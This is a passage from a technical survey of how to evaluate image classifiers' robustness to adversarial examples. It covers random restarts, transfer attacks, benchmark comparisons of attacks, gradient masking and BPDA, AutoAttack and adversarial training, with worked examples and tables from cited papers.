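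This evidence led them to conjecture that other gradient attacks would not do much better than PGD. They accept that it does not rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss. If one start in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 runs would still miss it about 90% of the time. All the runs also used the same loss, so the experiment could not detect failures that a different loss would expose.

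Restarts can be useful even when they reach similar final losses, because a small difference in loss can decide whether the network's answer is wrong. Networks with similar average losses can also differ in robust accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports two adversarially trained networks whose mean final losses under 20-step PGD differed by only 0.052, although their robust accuracies differed substantially. The comparison is imperfect because the losses were measured at a budget of 0.1 and the accuracies at 0.2.

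### The arithmetic of restarts

The evaluator combines several runs by counting an image as broken if any run produced a wrong answer within the budget. The SecML-Torch library's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles* shows this method and another that keeps the highest-loss result for each image. Checking for a wrong answer is the safer way to measure robust accuracy, as it is within a single run.

Let pᵢ be the probability that one run from a random start succeeds on input i. If the starts are independent, all k runs fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The expected attack success rate after k runs on n inputs is therefore

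S(k) = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

Suppose one run succeeds on 20% of images. That could mean that every image has a success probability of p = 0.2, or that half have p = 0.4 and the other half p = 0. It takes repeated runs to tell these cases apart.

| Runs | Every image has p = 0.2 | Half have p = 0.4, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 49.7% |
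| 100 | 100% | 50% |

The formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ therefore overestimates the true success rate if p is set to the average over images that vary in success rate and k is at least 2. This is because the formula is concave in p.

Restarts always have diminishing returns. Run k + 1 adds the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᵏ to the success rate, and each term in that average shrinks or stays at zero as k grows. Early runs break the images with high pᵢ and leave the difficult ones. In the mixed case, the first run breaks 20% of the images, the second breaks 15% of those left, and the eleventh breaks about 0.2% of those left by then.

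As k grows, S(k) approaches the share of inputs with pᵢ above zero. A curve that has levelled off may still be well below this limit. If some images have p = 0.001, ten runs break about 1% of them and 1,000 runs break about 63%. Even the limit can miss vulnerable inputs, because pᵢ may be zero when an adversarial perturbation exists. For example, if the computed gradient is zero throughout the allowed region, PGD never moves from its starting point, so each restart tests only one random point.

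At the opposite extreme, a single run broke all 20 test images on an undefended CIFAR-10 network in the SecML-Torch tutorial, so two more runs could not break any more. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran its PGD tests on image classifiers with three random starts per input. The success rates rose, but the comparison between the two types of network came out the same.

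The formula also assumes that the classifier always makes the same prediction for the same input. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns that repeated attempts on a randomised classifier can lower its measured accuracy by chance alone.

### More steps or more restarts

Computing gradients takes up most of an attack's running time, and the number of gradients is the number of steps per run times the number of runs. If the total is fixed, adding restarts leaves fewer steps for each run.

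In the two-unit example with a step size of 0.5, a run that starts to the left of zero crosses the boundary within two steps, but one that starts to the right never does. With ten gradients, a single ten-step run succeeds 30% of the time, while at least one of five two-step runs succeeds 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. On images, two-step runs are often too short to succeed from any start. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the runs until extra steps stop helping, then use the remaining gradients for restarts.

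A CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had already reached that point. Its robust accuracy was 57.4% under the standard attack and 57.2% under PGD with 100 steps. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on a subset of 1,000 images and got 52.9%. With a subset of that size, a point or two of the difference could be chance. The restarts also took a lot of computation, up to 100,000 gradients per image.

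The attacker can save some of these runs by attacking only the images that earlier rounds failed to break. In the mixed case above, ten rounds then take an average of 6.2 runs per image instead of ten.

Attacks can also randomize the step size. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) does this within a single PGD run and reports better results than classical PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with no extra computation.

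### Starting points that change the output

Uniform noise is an inefficient way to choose starting points. The effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel, so the network's scores hardly change. PGD therefore tends to start with the same highest-scoring wrong class, even when the starting images differ greatly pixel by pixel.

In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) choose a random direction in the space of scores instead. For each restart, their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes two sign steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores, projecting back into the budget after each step, and starts PGD from the result. Suppose the weights for the cat picture are −0.3 for "cat", −0.8 for "dog" and 0.9 for "truck". The two steps favour "truck" over "dog", so PGD may then move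 towards "truck" when it otherwise would not have. Another restart may draw weights that favour "dog".

Tashiro and colleagues measured the average distance between the score vectors of different starting points on a robust CIFAR-10 network. The distance was 0.38 for uniform noise and 6.41 for ODI. Replacing the ODI steps with ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so the extra diversity came from the random directions, not the two extra gradients.

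They then compared the two kinds of start with 20 restarts and the same number of gradient computations. ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.06% to 44.45% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network, and from 90.31% to 90.21% on Mądry's MNIST network. They suggest that ODI helped least on MNIST because that network is less nonlinear, so diverse inputs already produce fairly diverse outputs.

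Better starts can replace a great deal of computation. The table compares attacks on the CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | Steps × restarts | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, ODI starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.03% |
| Tuned PGD, ODI starts | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

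ODI did as well with 400 gradients per image as the tuned PGD attack did with 180,000. Its best result was only 0.03 points lower than that of MultiTargeted, which also directs the search towards different classes. The main advantage of ODI here is therefore its speed.

### Random transformations and unseen models

A black-box attacker who cannot query the target can still use a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation on another network, called the surrogate, and tries it on the target. These attacks often work because different networks make some of the same errors, but a stronger white-box attack does not necessarily transfer better.

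In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 15 brightness levels and tested the resulting images on Inception v4. FGSM succeeded on 64.6% of images against v3 and 23.5% against v4. The basic iterative method succeeded on 99.9% against v3 but only 14.8% against v4. They suggest the iterative method transferred less well because it overfits, with repeated steps exploiting details of one network's loss that other networks do not share.

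Their remedy borrows from training, where developers randomly alter the images to stop a network from memorising them. At each step, with probability 0.5, the attack enlarges the current image from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 329, then adds black borders at random to reach 330. It computes the gradient through this transformation and applies the step to the original-size image. Success on Inception v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. With momentum, the transformation raised it from 36.6% to 63.9%. (Expectation over transformation, a related method, averages over many random draws at each step. Xie and colleagues use one.)

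Resizing and shifting the image changes which pixels line up with which parts of the network. Parts of the gradient that depend on exact alignment differ from step to step and tend to cancel, while parts that persist across versions of the image add up and are more likely to affect a different network too.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report a broader benchmark comparison in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 for 1,000 ImageNet-type images, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps for the iterative attacks, then tested them on seven other undefended networks and five defences. Their published averages include results on the surrogate, the ResNet-50, but the last column here excludes them.

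| Attack | Surrogate | Vision transformer | Mean over the 12 unseen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| DEM: averages several resized copies | 99.9% | 48.2% | 65.5% |
| OPS: many transformations and random perturbations | 99.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

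Random resizing added about 12 points to the average for unseen targets, and averaging several resized copies at each step added another 20. Wang and colleagues explain that transformations make the gradient vary, and that accumulating gradients over several transformed images reduces this variance. The comparison holds the number of steps constant but not the number of gradients, so DEM and OPS compute more gradients per step. But without the transformations, the extra gradients would be redundant, because the same image gives the same gradient every time.

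The gains were much smaller on an adversarially trained target, where success was 40.6% with momentum alone and 41.4% with random resizing. Since the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, many of these successes may be errors the network makes without any attack.

Randomness can make an attack transfer less well. When Tramèr and colleagues put a random step before their single-step attack on Inception v3, the error rate it caused on Inception v4 fell from 39.2% to 37.2%. A single random step weakens the perturbation, and the attack has no later steps over which the noise can cancel out.

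Random resizing can make an attack less successful when the surrogate is adversarially trained. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) attacked four unseen ImageNet networks with and without resizing. Resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained network. They propose, as a candidate explanation and not an established one, that resizing shifts the gradient away from the correct direction on both kinds of surrogate but also averages out noise, and that adversarially trained networks benefit less because their gradients contain little noise. On CIFAR-100, the effect nearly vanished.

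Even with resizing, the robust surrogate produced the stronger attack, at 65.7% compared with 58.6%. But many transfer attacks apply random resizing by default, and an evaluator who leaves it on with a robust surrogate will overestimate the target's robustness.

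## Comparing attacks and recognising failed ones

A weak attack makes a network look robust, so an evaluator needs to know which attacks are strong and how to tell when one has failed. Papers that introduce new attacks are a poor guide because each compares its own attack with older ones on its own choice of networks, settings and running times, and the new attack usually wins.

### Equal query budgets

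AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, runs 102 implementations of about 20 attacks under the same conditions. Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute a gradient, both count, so an attack that needs one of each per step gets 1,000 steps. Limiting only the number of steps would favour attacks that use more passes per step.

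A wrapper around the network counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can finish its run but makes no more progress. AttackBench also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from the whole run, because many implementations return only the last one.

Fixed-budget attacks do not minimise the size of the perturbation, so AttackBench runs them at several values of ε. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until both outcomes have occurred, then uses binary search between the failing and successful values. The limit of 2,000 passes applies to all these runs combined.

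Every attack then has a distance for each image, which gives a curve of robust accuracy against ε. AttackBench compares this curve with a reference curve, built from the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. The optimality score is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*),

where ρ is the accuracy without attack, ε₀ is the value of ε at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A\* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to ε₀. The score is 100% if the attack matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it finds nothing below ε₀.

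The five images used earlier have smallest known distances of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, so ρε₀ = 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 and A\* = 0.034. An attack that finds 0.05 instead of 0.02 for the third image and matches the best result on the others has A = 0.040, and its score is 0.032/0.038, or 84%. If the hardest image needed a change of 0.9 instead of 0.09, an attack that made the same mistake would score 99%. A few very robust images can therefore push every attack's score towards 100%.

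### Which attacks score well

Cinà and colleagues averaged the scores over five CIFAR-10 networks and, separately, over four ImageNet networks. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Norm | Two of the best attacks | A weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4%, FMN 85.3% | PDPGD 39.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2%, Auto-PGD 90.9% | One gradient step 28.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9%, Auto-PGD 92.9% | DeepFool (Foolbox library) 40.6% |
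| ℓ∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6%, Auto-PGD 97.5% | FGSM 62.9% |

An attack can be strong in one norm and weak in another. For example, PDPGD performs best in ℓ1 but poorly in ℓ0. Auto-PGD performs well in three norms, even though it was designed for a fixed perturbation budget.

Attacks may use up to 2,000 passes, but some use far fewer. DeepFool used about 510 in ℓ2 because it stops at the first misclassified point, and FGSM used about 60. Their scores are low because they find larger perturbations, not because they use each pass inefficiently. Running time also varies among the strong attacks. On ImageNet in ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but Auto-PGD took three times as long.

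Nearly all the leading attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the length of the step. Many also shorten their steps during the run, and no first-placed attack uses a fixed step size. Fewer of the leading attacks use momentum or Adam. These comparisons are of whole attacks, so they do not prove that any one feature causes the high scores. The basic iterative method, which normally takes steps of fixed length, still scored 94.6% in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

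No attack scored 100% in any norm. Even the best one misses some small perturbations that another attack finds, which is a good reason to run several.

### Differences between implementations

Two libraries can give very different results for nominally the same attack. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% with its designers' code but only about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the default number of random starts, which is five in the Toolbox and one in the original code. The extra starts use up the allowed passes at large values of ε, before the search reaches smaller ones. Restarts usually strengthen an attack, so the Toolbox version might do much better with a higher limit on passes.

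On ImageNet, the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97.0% in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, and the original code used cross-entropy. The difference in loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

Some implementations of C&W and FAB compute the gradients of two scores separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes instead of one. Other attack implementations contain errors. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless the network misclassifies every starting image. Foolbox's version of the same attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in ℓ1, even with no limit on perturbation size.

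Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise these results in *Evaluating the Evaluators* and present a public leaderboard that accepts new attacks. Adding an attack does not require rerunning the old ones, but it can lower their scores, because the reference curve falls whenever an attack finds a smaller perturbation. The paper also points to the European AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems; a certificate based on a faulty attack could be worthless.

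The reference curve also has a weakness: every attack in AttackBench uses gradients, so a network with misleading gradients can make them all fail at once. One of the five CIFAR-10 networks uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and makes the scores jump as the input changes. When Croce and Hein tested this defence, their best gradient attack left 32.34% robust accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.44%.

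### How defences hide their gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

- **Non-differentiable steps.** A defence may round each pixel to a few levels before classifying the image. Rounding turns a smooth score into a staircase, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. Numerical errors can also destroy the gradient.
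- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** Some defences clean an image by running a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The chain rule then multiplies many factors together. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 give more than 600 million.
- **Random gradients.** If the defence draws new random numbers for every query, the gradient for one draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average over many draws, which is expectation over transformation (EOT).

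### Substituting a usable gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack defences with non-differentiable steps. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but replaces the non-differentiable step with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. If the step returns something close to its input, as rounding does, the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

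Suppose a classifier takes one pixel x as input, rounds it to the nearest tenth, and computes the score 0.43 − (rounded value). A negative score is an error. At x = 0.42, the rounded value is 0.4 and the score is 0.03. The true gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the pixel unchanged. BPDA treats the rounding as having slope 1, which gives a gradient of −1, so the attacker brightens the pixel. With steps of 0.02, the pixel moves to 0.44, which still rounds to 0.4, and then to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. The score is now −0.07, so the attack has succeeded.

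The forward pass has to keep the real rounding. Without it, the score at 0.44 would be −0.01, and the attacker would stop there even though the real classifier still gives the right answer. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes was far less effective and did not work at all against one defence. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

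Some defences need a substitute other than the identity function. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones followed by zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. The substitute replaces each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. The defence's inventors had reported 50% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, using their own attack. BPDA reduced it to 0%.

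The encoding's inventors had also combined it with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the network having trained against the inventors' weaker attack and not adapted to a stronger one.

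BPDA also works against defences that clean the image through a long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move an image towards more typical ones before classification. Its inventors claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed an attack through the whole system as too difficult. Because the cleaned image resembles the original, Athalye and colleagues skipped the cleaning on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 9%. An attacker can also avoid differentiating through the cleaning by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

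Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, that were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, an image-cleaning method called Defense-GAN, partly. It still classified 55% of attacked MNIST digits correctly. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks could not push their accuracy below what their inventors had claimed.

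### Checks for a failed attack

The evaluation of thermometer encoding already contained a warning. Images attacked on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack on the defended network left 80%. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have been failing. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of gradient masking:

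1. A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) adds that more iterations should raise the success rate.

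The defence in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) passes several checks for gradient masking. The paper reports 76.81% accuracy under one step of PGD, 44.83% under 40 steps, and 70.13% under attacks transferred from another network. Accuracy fell to 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and reached zero with a practically unlimited budget. The paper concludes that the defence does not use gradient masking, but this conclusion is too strong because each check can miss a failure.

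The unlimited-budget check works because an attacker with no limit can replace the whole image with one from another class, so a success rate below 100% must be due to a flaw in the attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that PGD failed this check on Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence. But an attack can pass the check and still fail at a realistic budget. On the two-unit network from earlier, PGD from x = 1 always succeeds once the budget exceeds 3 but fails at 2.5, where a successful perturbation also exists. The success rate still increases with the budget here, so the fifth sign is also absent.

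When the computed gradient is exactly zero, PGD gives the same result after 1,000 steps as after one. The success rate also stops rising when an attack has converged on a robust network, so a success rate that stays flat as steps are added could have either cause.

Random sampling would find errors in the two-unit network, because a tenth of the points within a budget of 2.5 are misclassified. It is far less useful on images, where the effects of random changes mostly cancel. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* sampled 100,000 random points around each image that PGD had failed to break and found no errors, but this is only weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist near those images.

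A gradient-free attack can expose gradient masking only if it is strong enough. On a CIFAR-10 network that Wang and Zhang trained in 2019, robust accuracy was 59.09% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss and 64.22% under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. Square Attack was the weaker of the two, so the comparison showed no sign of masking. Yet when Croce and Hein switched Auto-PGD to a targeted DLR loss, robust accuracy fell to 33.61%.

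A defence can pass all five checks while relying on masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and had passed the checks in its inventors' tests. They trained networks with and without the noise on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes. At a budget of 4/255, ordinary PGD left 50.94% accuracy without noise and 60.60% with it. When the attacker averaged gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy with noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

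Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers that treated the five signs as a test for masking, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. Failing a check is strong evidence that something is wrong with the evaluation, but passing is only weak evidence that the defence works.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's response was AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning:

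- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, with one run for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, the only minimum-norm attack of the four, also aimed at nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and needs only the network's scores.

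AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. The attacks work in different ways, so a defence that stops one may not stop the others. The table gives the robust accuracy of five networks under each attack. The networks are named after the groups that trained them.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
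| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 (k-winners-take-all) | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan, CIFAR-10 | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

FAB left accuracy on Xiao's network at 79.28%, the same as without an attack. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four components. On its worst network, it left accuracy 12 points higher than the best component did. The equivalent gaps were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

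Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The exception was a network whose creators had run PGD with 180 restarts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 percentage points of their result.

AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that covers more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known accuracy, because other attacks sometimes lower the accuracy further. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test. It uses the same settings for every network, so it does not replace an adaptive attack.

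### A defence based on reinforcement learning

These checks can reveal a lot about a recent claim of robustness. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, at random half the time, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

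Zou and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning produces small gradients whose direction keeps changing. Successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 in an ordinary network, so the steps mostly pointed the same way, but about −0.2 in the reinforcement-learning network. This describes gradient masking, and Zou and colleagues accept that adversarial perturbations still exist and are only harder to find.

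The network fails the black-box check. In the transfer experiment, its accuracy was 48.84% under perturbations computed on the network itself, but only 8.29% under perturbations computed on the ordinary network. Accuracy also fell only from 71.17% to 69.05% as the ℓ2 budget rose from 0.5 to 2.

Their results for different norms allow a stricter check. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of at most 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2 could therefore use any perturbation that an ℓ∞ attack finds at 8/255. If the ℓ2 attack works properly, accuracy under it should be no higher than under the ℓ∞ attack in the same row of the table.

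| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ budget | Greatest ℓ2 length | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.17% | 2/255 | 0.43 | 71.88% |
| 1.0 | 70.11% | 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.28% |
| 2.0 | 69.05% | 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.76% |
| 3.5 | 65.52% | 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.18% |

At budgets of 1 and above, the ℓ2 attack missed a large share of the adversarial perturbations within its budget. If both sets of results describe the same trained network, its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7 is at most 4.18%, not 55.77%. The corresponding upper limit for the ordinary network is 0.29%, so the two networks may differ slightly, but by far less than 50 points.

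Zou and colleagues argue that the ℓ∞ attack succeeds because taking the sign discards the size of the gradient. This cannot be the full explanation, since their ℓ2 attack also discards the size by rescaling the gradient to a fixed length before each step. Repeating the ℓ2 attack with the margin or DLR loss would show whether rounding errors in the cross-entropy gradient cause it to fail.

AutoAttack also removed most of reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary training. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at 16.71% for reinforcement learning and 15.42% for ordinary training, and the figures listed for Square Attack are 11.96% and 11.6%. The Square Attack figures are probably running totals, not results for that attack alone, because the listed accuracies never rise from one AutoAttack component to the next, and those for targeted Auto-PGD and FAB are identical for every network.

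The more credible result is that reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training kept 32.41% accuracy at the end of the AutoAttack run, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. However, Zou and colleagues did not design an adaptive attack against the combination. The reinforcement-learning networks also trained for 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the reward from that of longer training.

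## Training a network on attacked inputs

Adversarial training applies an attack to the training inputs and trains the network to classify the attacked copies correctly. It has resisted attacks better than the other defences described so far, including in the tests by Athalye and colleagues.

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest total loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest total worst-case loss:

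minimise over θ the sum Σᵢ max L(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), with each maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The inner maximization is a fixed-budget attack on one training input, and the outer minimization is training. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues used PGD in 2017. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so the developer has to attack the inputs again each time the weights change.

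### The exact solution for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner problem has an exact solution. Let the label y be 1 or −1, so that the margin is m = y(w·x + b), and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−m)), the usual choice for logistic regression. The loss always rises as the margin falls. By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖_q, and the linear formulas give a perturbation that does so. The worst-case loss is therefore

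log(1 + e^(−m′)), where m′ = m − ε‖w‖_q.

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ version. In the running example, w = (3, 4) and the margin at (2, 1) is 8. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lowers the margin to 8 − 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 4.5.

The formula shows how adversarial training can correct a tilted boundary. Suppose again that the first input value is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) both give every point a margin of 1, so their ordinary training loss is the same. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 reduces the margins to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, respectively, so the untilted boundary has the lower adversarial training loss.

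Weight decay, which adds a penalty such as λ‖w‖₁ to the loss, also discourages large weights, but it applies the same pressure however well the classifier is doing. In adversarial training the norm is inside the loss, so the pressure shrinks as correct predictions become more confident. Each input contributes ε/(1 + e^(m′)), which is half of ε when m′ = 0 but only about 1% of ε when m′ = 4.5.

Adversarial training doesn't penalize large weights as such. In the running example, doubling w and b doubles the weight-decay penalty but lowers the worst-case loss, because m′ rises from 4.5 to 9. Larger weights raise the worst-case loss only when m′ is negative, meaning that the boundary is closer than ε.

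The problem becomes unsolvable if the attacker's budget is too large. In the example with classes at −1 and 1, an attacker with a budget above 1 can move each class past the midpoint. Setting all the weights to zero then gives the lowest worst-case loss, but the resulting classifier ignores its input.

### One training step

For a neural network, PGD approximates the inner maximum. One training step has four parts:

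1. Take a small batch of training inputs.
2. Run N steps of PGD on each input, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked inputs, treating the perturbations as constants.
4. Update the weights, then start again with the next batch.

Adversarial training with an N-step attack computes N + 1 gradients per input at each training step, compared with one in ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, timed Mądry's seven-step CIFAR-10 training at about 83 hours on a single graphics card. They cut the time for seven-step training to 69 minutes by using a different network, a shorter training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic.

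The weight update treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights also changes that perturbation. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined as a maximum. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single perturbation maximizes it, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. A small allowed change to the maximizing perturbation cannot raise the loss to first order, so only the direct effect of the weights matters.

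We can check this on the linear classifier, where the worst ℓ∞ input is x − εy·sign(w). With the perturbation held constant, the gradient of the margin at that input with respect to w is yx − ε·sign(w). Differentiating the worst-case margin, m − ε‖w‖₁, gives the same result.

In practice, PGD may not find the maximum. Suppose a network has one weight θ and only two perturbations matter: A, with loss 2 − θ, and B, with loss 3θ. At θ = 0.6 the losses are 1.4 and 1.8, so B is the worst case. If the attack finds only A, the training step raises θ, say to 0.7. The loss at A falls to 1.3, so training seems to be working, but the worst-case loss rises to 2.1. At θ = 0.5 the two losses are equal, so even an exact attack can return A, and a step based on A alone would raise the loss at B.

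Adversarial training therefore optimises the network against a particular attack. Whether this also makes the network robust to other attacks has to be tested.

### DeepFool's fine-tuning experiment

In an early test in 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and trained each for five more passes on attacked images only. One version used DeepFool's perturbations and another used FGSM's, which were about five times as large on average. The attacked images stayed the same for all five passes.

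Training on DeepFool images increased the average perturbation needed to fool a network by 50% for the MNIST networks and by about 40% for a CIFAR-10 network. Training on FGSM images could make a network less robust, and it also raised the error rate on ordinary images.

| Network | Test error before | After DeepFool images | After FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
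| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To check, they trained networks on DeepFool perturbations doubled and tripled in length, and these networks were less robust. They suggest that such large changes can turn a digit into a different one, making its label wrong.

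The size of the perturbations cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM changed the pixels of LeNet's digits by about 0.26, yet Mądry and colleagues later trained a robust MNIST network on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They computed new perturbations throughout training, while the 2015 experiment used a fixed set of FGSM images, each made with a single gradient step.

The 2015 robustness gains are also uncertain because they were measured with DeepFool. A 50% longer perturbation could mean that the boundary moved away or that DeepFool became worse at finding it. The second explanation is a real possibility because DeepFool missed many perturbations that other attacks found on the adversarially trained MNIST network that Rony and colleagues attacked. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a similar problem with FGSM, which exaggerated the benefit of FGSM training and missed an initial loss of robustness.

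### What now counts as evidence

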